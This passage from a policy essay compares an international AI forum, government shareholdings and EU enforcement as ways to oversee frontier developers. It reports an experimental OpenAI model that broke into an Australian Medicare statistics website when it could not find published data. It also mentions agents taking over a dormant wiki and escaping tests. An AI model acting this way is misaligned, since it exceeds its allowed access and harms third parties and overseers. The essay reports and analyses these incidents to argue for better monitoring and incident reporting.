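If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after four years a developer could match a 10^26-operation model with about 6 × 10^24 operations. That would take 1,800 of the same chips for 100 days, or fewer if chips had also become faster. The developer could then build a model with abilities that the forum considered dangerous in 2026 without having to test it.

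If the forum kept lowering the threshold, it would soon be inspecting universities and small companies, and eventually home computers. Baker and colleagues conclude that no fixed limit is likely to work indefinitely. They propose using verification to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments have time to understand a new ability and prepare defences before it spreads. Limits on chip production could buy more time, but would be expensive.

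Checking training against a threshold also reveals little about how people use the finished model. Someone who stole Marlow's doubtful model could use it for a cyberattack with far fewer chips than Marlow needed to train it. Developers also run internal models that the public never sees, so tests on products on sale would miss them. In June 2026, one of these internal models broke into an Australian government website.

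### The Medicare breach as a test of reporting rules

OpenAI asked an experimental model to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model was supposed to use published figures. When it had trouble finding them, it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and looked through internal files and source code, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

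The model lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. A rule on large training runs might have led to tests that revealed this kind of behaviour, but only if the testers had given the model a similar task. Cutting off its live internet access would have been a more direct protection, and OpenAI has since done this in its research environments.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from nearly 100 pages of government emails and messages. The breach happened on 18 June in the US (19 June in Australia). After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of agent runs, and by 12 August it had recorded the Medicare breach. On 10 September the company emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

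Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September. Altman had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, but the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report relaying Guardian Australia.

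A forum could have required developers to report such a breach within three days of discovering it. The other holder in the comparison below is a government that owns 5% of OpenAI on the terms of the Intel deal.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Forum with a three-day rule | Passive 5% shareholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent breaks in | Knows nothing | Knows nothing |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach | Receives a report by 15 August | Knows nothing |
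| 1 September | Altman meets Marles | Has had the report for over two weeks | Knows nothing |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | Could have warned Australia 26 days earlier | Knows nothing |
| Late September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | Already knows | Learns with the public |

Altman's July proposal did not mention any duty to report incidents. A forum with only the functions he described might not have learned of the breach any sooner than the shareholder did.

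A board seat would have helped the US government, as a shareholder, only if OpenAI's managers had told the board in August. Even then, Australia might have waited until September, because the US government's directors would normally have to keep board papers confidential. The US government would also have had a financial reason to stay quiet.

Even the three-day rule would have left a long delay, because 55 of the 84 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. Only better monitoring could have shortened those 55 days. IT-Online quotes OpenAI as saying that its current systems would have detected the activity and called staff to review it urgently. If so, a forum that required such monitoring as well as prompt reports might have warned Australia in June.

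OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company needs time to investigate, but it can send a short warning first. The extra weeks also did not make the notification email reliable. In it, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but IT-Online's account of OpenAI's later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. A forum should therefore ask for a quick first report and require corrections afterwards.

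OpenAI published its reporting rules on 16 September. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks: publication within six business days for incidents ready to disclose, within 12 business days for those needing a minor investigation, and no fixed timetable for complex cases. Counted from 12 August, the 12-day limit would have required publication by 28 August, before Altman met Marles. But incidents that affect outsiders go on the third track, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible.

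The risk that attackers could use a weakness before the victim has fixed it is a good reason to delay publication, but not to delay telling the victim. A forum could receive a confidential report immediately, make sure the right officials had seen it, and publish the details later. It would need staff on duty at all hours, or its reports might sit unread, as OpenAI's email did.

The forum would also have to decide what counts as a reportable incident. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring but did not disclose this because it did not consider it a security incident, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI's own framework still leaves such judgments to the company. OpenAI said that the industry had no common disclosure standard and that it was working on a way to report incidents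 to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Those reports could help the US government, but Australia would still depend on someone in the US to pass on the warning.

### What the EU can already enforce

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission has these powers without owning shares in any of the developers. If Marlow had sales of $1 billion, its maximum fine would be $30 million. Marlow might pay that to keep a valuable model on sale, but losing its European customers would be much harder to bear.

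Developers of the most powerful models must also test for misuse, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks, as the Arabic-language news site Arab48 explains. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the example. The Commission can add models trained with less computation, based on their capabilities or number of users. This partly keeps the law from becoming outdated as better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train powerful models.

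The Commission's AI Office could enforce something close to the forum's testing rule, because it can demand records of how a developer trained and tested a model, and the developer risks a fine if it lies. But the office mostly relies on what companies declare, so it would struggle to find a secret training run in Texas. The act also mainly covers models on the EU market, so it might not apply to a model that Marlow trained solely for its own use in the US.

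The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A request does not mean the Commission has found a violation.

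In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not apply to models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that it does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This reading would let the Commission act after an escape, but it would not require precautions inside the test. Even if the courts accept it, the Medicare breach might fall outside the act because the affected website was Australian.

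By early December the Commission had not announced any fine or market restriction under these powers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

Such cases can last a long time. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. That may suit a complicated investigation, but a fine imposed years later would not contain a dangerous model. In an emergency the Commission would have to restrict the model quickly, and it has not shown that it can do this as fast as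 Washington did with its June export order.

Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a formal case could also become a trade dispute. A forum might help if the US agreed there to the same rules on testing and incident reports. The Commission could then cite a shared standard when it punished an American developer, much as European officials cite ICAO's standards when they ban an airline. Without that agreement, it would be enforcing a European law over the US government's objections.

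## What shares can do that rules cannot, and the reverse

The EU's AI Act does not make clear whether it covers a model that escapes from a test, so lawyers can argue about it. Every rule leaves gaps like this, and someone has to decide what happens in them. Economists have used this problem to work out when a government should own a business and when it should write rules or contracts for a private owner.

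### Why it matters who owns what the contract leaves open

In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Hart, Shleifer and Vishny asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a private company to do so. In their main example, prisons, a contract can specify the basic service, but nobody can list in advance every way of saving money that might make a prison more dangerous, such as hiring cheaper guards. Economists call such a contract incomplete. The prison's owner has the residual control rights, the authority to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Hart and colleagues added that any regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract, so the argument also applies to a standard for AI.

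In their model, a manager can put effort into ideas that cut costs but also lower quality, and into ideas that raise quality. A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, but has to negotiate with the government to be paid for an improvement, and the two split the gain equally. A manager employed by the state needs permission for both. The state can also replace him and still use part of his idea, so he usually gets less than half the gain.

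The table shows where each of them stops adding effort. The manager puts effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves *c* and does harm *b*. The manager also puts effort *i* into improvements, which are worth *β* to the public. A prime marks the effect of one more dollar of effort, and *λ* is the fraction of an idea's value that the state cannot get without the manager.

| | Cutting costs | Improving quality |
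|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private owner | c′(e) = 1 | ½ β′(i) = 1 |
| State employee | (λ/2) [c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | (λ/2) β′(i) = 1 |

The private owner cuts costs too much because he ignores the harm *b* when deciding how much to cut. The state employee takes the harm into account, but he gets so little of any gain that he does too little of everything, including cost-cutting.

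Suppose Marlow runs AI models for the government under a contract that doesn't mention night-time security staff. With $5 million of effort, its manager could find a way to operate with fewer of them, which would save $10 million but do $8 million of harm to the public. Society would lose $3 million. A private Marlow would go ahead, because it would keep the $10 million and others would suffer the harm. In a state-owned Marlow, the manager would bargain over the $2 million left after subtracting the harm. He would get at most $1 million, too little to justify the effort, so he wouldn't go ahead.

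The manager could also spend $8 million on a better way to detect misuse, worth $20 million to the public. If Marlow were privately owned, it would negotiate a payment of $10 million and do the work. If the state owned Marlow and could get half the value without the manager, he would bargain only over the other half and receive $5 million, less than the $8 million he would have to spend. With both the detection method and the cost cut available, private ownership leaves society $9 million better off than state ownership. If only the cost cut is available, state ownership is better by $3 million.

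Private ownership is better when cutting costs does little harm to quality, or when there is little to cut and state employees have weak incentives. State ownership is better when the harm from cost cuts nearly equals the savings, and either quality improvements are unimportant or state employees have good reason to make them. Costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality may be higher or lower.

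### How well the model fits a frontier developer

The best argument for state ownership here is that the dangers of a frontier model are hard to specify in advance. Hart and colleagues found that competition can solve this problem if customers can judge quality and go elsewhere. Marlow's customers will notice if its models write bad code. But they may not notice or care that a model could help someone attack a power grid, and the victims may never have been customers.

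On the other hand, AI safety depends heavily on new ideas, and in the model, private ownership works better when improvements matter. Good AI researchers are hard to replace, so a state employer might have to give them a generous share of the gains. Thomas doubts that Congress would allow salaries like that.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. Hart and colleagues assumed that the savings from a cost cut exceed the harm it does, but an AI disaster could do far more harm than any developer could save. They also assumed that the government can see what the manager is doing, even if it couldn't prove it in court. A government that doesn't know about Marlow's shortcut can't forbid it, even if the government owns the company.

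Politicians may also have motives of their own. In one version of the model, a corrupt politician privatises too much because he can sell a business cheaply in return for a bribe. In another, a politician who wants votes keeps too many businesses under state ownership because he can give jobs to his supporters. So evidence that officials abuse their power does not by itself favour either private or state ownership.

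The argument is about control, which a passive 5% stake does not provide. Marlow's managers would still dismiss the night staff if the government held such a stake. People drafting a golden share, like people drafting a rule, have to foresee which decisions it should cover.

A law can sometimes give officials the same discretion as an owner. If Amodei's proposed agency could block any model it judged dangerous, for reasons not written down beforehand, it would have much of an owner's residual control over every developer in the country. An international forum is unlikely to get that much discretion, since governments seldom let other governments decide cases that no agreed rule covers.

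### Golden shares and minority stakes in practice

The US government received a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025, when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company. The share pays no dividend, but the company needs the president's consent for certain decisions, including some plant closures. That September, U.S. Steel told workers that it would stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned the chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to prevent this, and the company reversed its decision. The veto worked quickly because the share's terms already covered this kind of dispute. The government used it to protect jobs, but a president might use a similar share in an AI developer for whatever purpose he or she cared about most.

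In China, state-backed funds have bought 1% stakes in subsidiaries of some technology companies. The 2021 stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary came with one of its three board seats. A stake in a subsidiary of the social network Weibo came with a board seat and a veto over some decisions about content. The effect of these rights is hard to judge because Chinese regulators already have so much power. They stopped the financial company Ant from listing in 2020 and fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the next year, and they didn't need shares to do either. The Weibo stake also illustrates how a government could use a veto over an AI model to control what the model tells people.

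Research on ordinary minority stakes mostly measures financial performance. Carlos Inoue, Sergio Lazzarini and Aldo Musacchio found in 2013 that stakes held by Brazil's state development bank raised companies' return on assets, though the benefit shrank as the country's institutions improved. This finding is little help in predicting whether a company with a state shareholder would test its products more carefully.

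### Whether public owners follow the rules

The evidence on safety and pollution is better for facilities that governments own outright. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities, using data on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the US Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the US Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities.

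They used regressions to compare facilities that were similar in other measured ways, such as size, past violations, and local income and poverty. They also allowed for differences between states and years.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking any clean-air requirement | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious clean-air violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
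| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment for breaking clean-air rules | 1% less likely | No |
| A fine for breaking clean-air rules | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action against a water utility | 3% less likely | No |

The differences in compliance are relative to the average, and some are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke a clean-air requirement in a given year, so a 9% increase is roughly one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included other air polluters, such as factories, the difference between public and private owners was no longer significant. The facilities may also differ in ways the regressions did not account for. For example, public hospitals often have less money.

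Konisky and Teodoro think politics explains much of the gap. A private company can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while a public agency may need politicians to approve higher charges. Regulators also have less leverage over an agency. If they fine it, the public pays, and the Environmental Protection Agency could not realistically shut down the US Navy. An agency with allies in the legislature may even get the law changed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered species and then won an exemption from Congress.

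These results are consistent with Hart and colleagues, because Konisky and Teodoro counted breaches of written rules, while the case for ownership concerns harm that the rules don't cover. A state-owned Marlow might refuse to dismiss its night staff and still file its incident reports late. The 29% gap in water testing and reporting is probably the most relevant to AI, because failing to test a model or report the results is a similar lapse. The findings apply mainly to nationalisation, less to a 51% stake and hardly at all to a passive 5%. They also don't mean that a government has to sell everything it owns. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) quotes Konisky as saying that privatisation is "not the only solution", and lists stronger incentives and more help with compliance as alternatives.

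### When profit favours safety

A profit motive can make an owner more careful if accidents are expensive. Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in safety at those reactors with changes at unsold reactors and found that safety improved after the sales, although many people had feared that the buyers would cut spending on safety.

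Her measures included emergency shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. Hausman suggests that the buyers took more care because they sold electricity at market prices and lost a lot of money whenever a reactor was offline. The old owners had been allowed to charge prices that covered their costs, so they lost less from an outage. Most of the old owners were also private companies, so the study compares two kinds of private incentive and does not test state ownership.

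The improvement may also have been smaller than Hausman estimated. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in this kind of research and found a much weaker effect. The effect on emergency shutdowns was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in *Comment* (2019). Even on Lei and Tsai's figures, the sales do not appear to have made the reactors less safe.

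An AI developer also loses money when its model is unavailable, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Fable 5. Hausman's explanation depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, so a credible threat to withdraw an unsafe model might have a similar effect on Marlow. She gives two warnings that matter even more for AI. Records of minor accidents don't directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, and an owner who expects to close a plant soon has less reason to maintain it. A developer that is running out of money, or thinks a competitor is about to overtake it, may likewise have less reason to keep its model safe.

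### What a safety rule would cost a public shareholder

Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, was among those who saw a possible regulatory conflict in OpenAI's offer. The financial size of that conflict is easy to estimate. If a new safety rule cut 10% from the $852 billion valuation in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026), OpenAI's shareholders would lose $85.2 billion in total. A public fund would bear $4.26 billion of that loss if it held 5% of the shares, or $42.6 billion if it held half.

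A government without any shares already has a similar conflict of interest because it taxes profits, so the stake would mostly add to an existing conflict. If OpenAI eventually pays the full 21% federal rate, its $852 billion valuation reflects the 79% of future profits left after tax, and the government's tax claim is worth about $226 billion. A rule that cut those profits by 10% would cost the Treasury about $23 billion in present value, more than five times what the fund would lose.

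But officials may react very differently to the two losses. Lost future tax never appears in an account, while a fall in the fund's value would be public the same day and might reduce a payment that voters expect. Trump evidently pays attention to such figures. In May he said he should have asked for a larger stake in Intel, as Avcioglu reports.

Supporters of a public stake have several possible replies.

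Non-voting shares would reduce political interference by stopping officials from using votes to run the company, but the fund would still lose $4.26 billion, so the financial motive would remain.

The managers of an independent fund would not answer to the AI regulator and would have no direct way to influence it, but the president and Congress would still oversee both the fund and the regulator. Norway avoids much of the problem because its oil fund invests only abroad, so Norwegian regulators rarely make rules for companies in which the fund holds shares. A fund meant to hold shares in American developers cannot invest only abroad. Even in Norway, parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions in November 2025 while it reviewed them, after the finance minister warned that they might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies.

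Equal stakes in all developers would reduce favouritism between them, but would not protect the fund from a rule that slowed the whole industry. If the fund held 5% of the $14 trillion group in the Sanders bill, a 10% fall in the group's value would cost the fund $70 billion.

Selling the shares and buying a broad mix of others would remove most of the conflict, but it would also give up most of the future growth in AI companies, which was the main reason for wanting the shares.

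Equal stakes could have the useful side effect of weakening the race between AI developers, because an owner of all of them doesn't gain when one beats another. Common ownership may have weakened competition between airlines. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that air fares on the average US route were 3% to 7% higher because the same investors owned shares in competing airlines, though other economists dispute this. It seems unwise to rely on such an effect from a shareholder who has promised not to influence the companies.

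Altman wants his forum to resist "commercial pressures", as quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company*. A government with 5% of every developer would also share in the profits behind those pressures, and the forum would depend on that government to enforce its standards.

### What other countries would get from an American stake

A stake held by Washington would pay nothing to anyone abroad. Wealthy governments can buy their own stakes, but Kenya has no fund comparable to Abu Dhabi's MGX or Singapore's GIC. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its shares, according to Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. MGX has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. GIC, a sovereign fund, had put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic, and its holding was worth around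 $15 billion at the listing price, according to UA.News' *Сінгапурський фонд GIC має намір зберегти інвестиції в ШІ-компанію Anthropic*.

Some governments might demand free shares instead. Indranil Bandyopadhyay of the research firm Forrester expects other countries to ask for arrangements like Washington's as a condition of access to their markets, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, say reports*. If twenty governments each got 5% of OpenAI, they would own all of it. Shares would probably go only to countries with large markets.

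Washington could also give away part of its own holding. A fifth of a 5% stake in OpenAI is worth $8.5 billion, or about $1.30 for each of the roughly 6.5 billion people outside the US and China. At a 4% payout, each person would get about five cents a year. Most countries would gain far more from reliable access to the models and early warning of their dangers, both of which depend on rules.

### The six aims compared

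The entries for a forum assume that the main AI countries join it and enforce its rules. The historical cases are imperfect comparisons because none involved a frontier developer.

| Public aim | Forum | Passive stake | Controlling stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe conduct | Common minimum rules for all developers. *US and EU restrictions back ICAO's standards* | Nothing direct. *The US cannot direct Intel* | Can order steps that no rule requires, but may not. *RBS failed a 2016 stress test under state ownership* |
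| Information | Reports and inspections, with gaps. *The IAEA missed Iraq's secret programme* | What other shareholders get. *Intel* | Board papers, if the owner reads them and asks questions. *Complaints brought RBS's abuses to light* |
| Restraint of racing | Less reason to undercut others. *The 1988 Basel accord* | Nothing reliable. *Intel's terms don't bind its competitors* | Restrains one company, while states may still race. *The US and Soviet nuclear programmes* |
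| Share of profits | None, unless members own something together. *Intelsat paid its members* | Yes, with a risk of loss. *Intel's shares rose sharply* | Yes, with larger gains or losses. *Gain on AIG, loss on RBS* |
| Access for other countries | Possible if suppliers agree. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* | None. *Alaska's fund pays only residents* | Only if the owner shares. *The US shared satellites through Intelsat* |
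| Control in an emergency | Can warn members, who must act themselves. *Countries grounded the 737 MAX one by one* | None. *Intel* | Can replace managers or provide money. *Britain rescued RBS in 2008* |

A forum combined with passive stakes would serve more of the aims than either would alone, because the forum could set standards and the stakes could raise money. But nobody would gain the power to stop a release, and a government enforcing the forum's standards would lose money on its stakes when those standards were strict. A tax on all AI companies could raise the money without tying the government to particular companies, though it would miss the early growth that shares capture.

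For emergencies, each government could take a golden share, which would carry a veto over new models, in the developers based in its country. It could then promise the forum to veto any model that failed the agreed tests. A golden share need not pay a dividend, so the government would not have $4.26 billion at risk. An ordinary law could create the same veto and would automatically cover developers founded later, so the golden share makes most sense where a legislature is unwilling to act. Either way, the forum would need rules against using the veto for censorship or to protect jobs.

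If a government does take control of a developer, a forum becomes more useful, for the same reason that outside safety ratings matter more for state-owned airlines. If Marlow were state-owned and skipped the tests, other countries could refuse its models, much as the FAA kept Thai Airways from resuming its American flights.
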